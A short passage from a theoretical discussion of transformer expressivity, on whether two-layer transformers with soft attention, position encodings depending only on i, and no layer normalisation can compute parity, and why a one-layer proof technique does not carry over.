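The known two-layer constructions rely on the assumptions of either Chiang and Cholak (full attention and the encoding i/n) or Yang and colleagues (hard attention and layer normalisation with ε = 0). Published constructions that use soft attention, a position encoding that depends only on i, and no layer normalisation have at least three layers. Whether two layers can be enough in that setting is open.

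The one-layer proof does not extend to a second layer. A score in the second layer depends on vectors that combine many bits, and the softmax takes its exponential, so the attention weights are no longer degree-1 polynomials. A proof that two layers fail would also have to use the restriction on the positional encoding, because two layers can compute parity with the encoding i/n.
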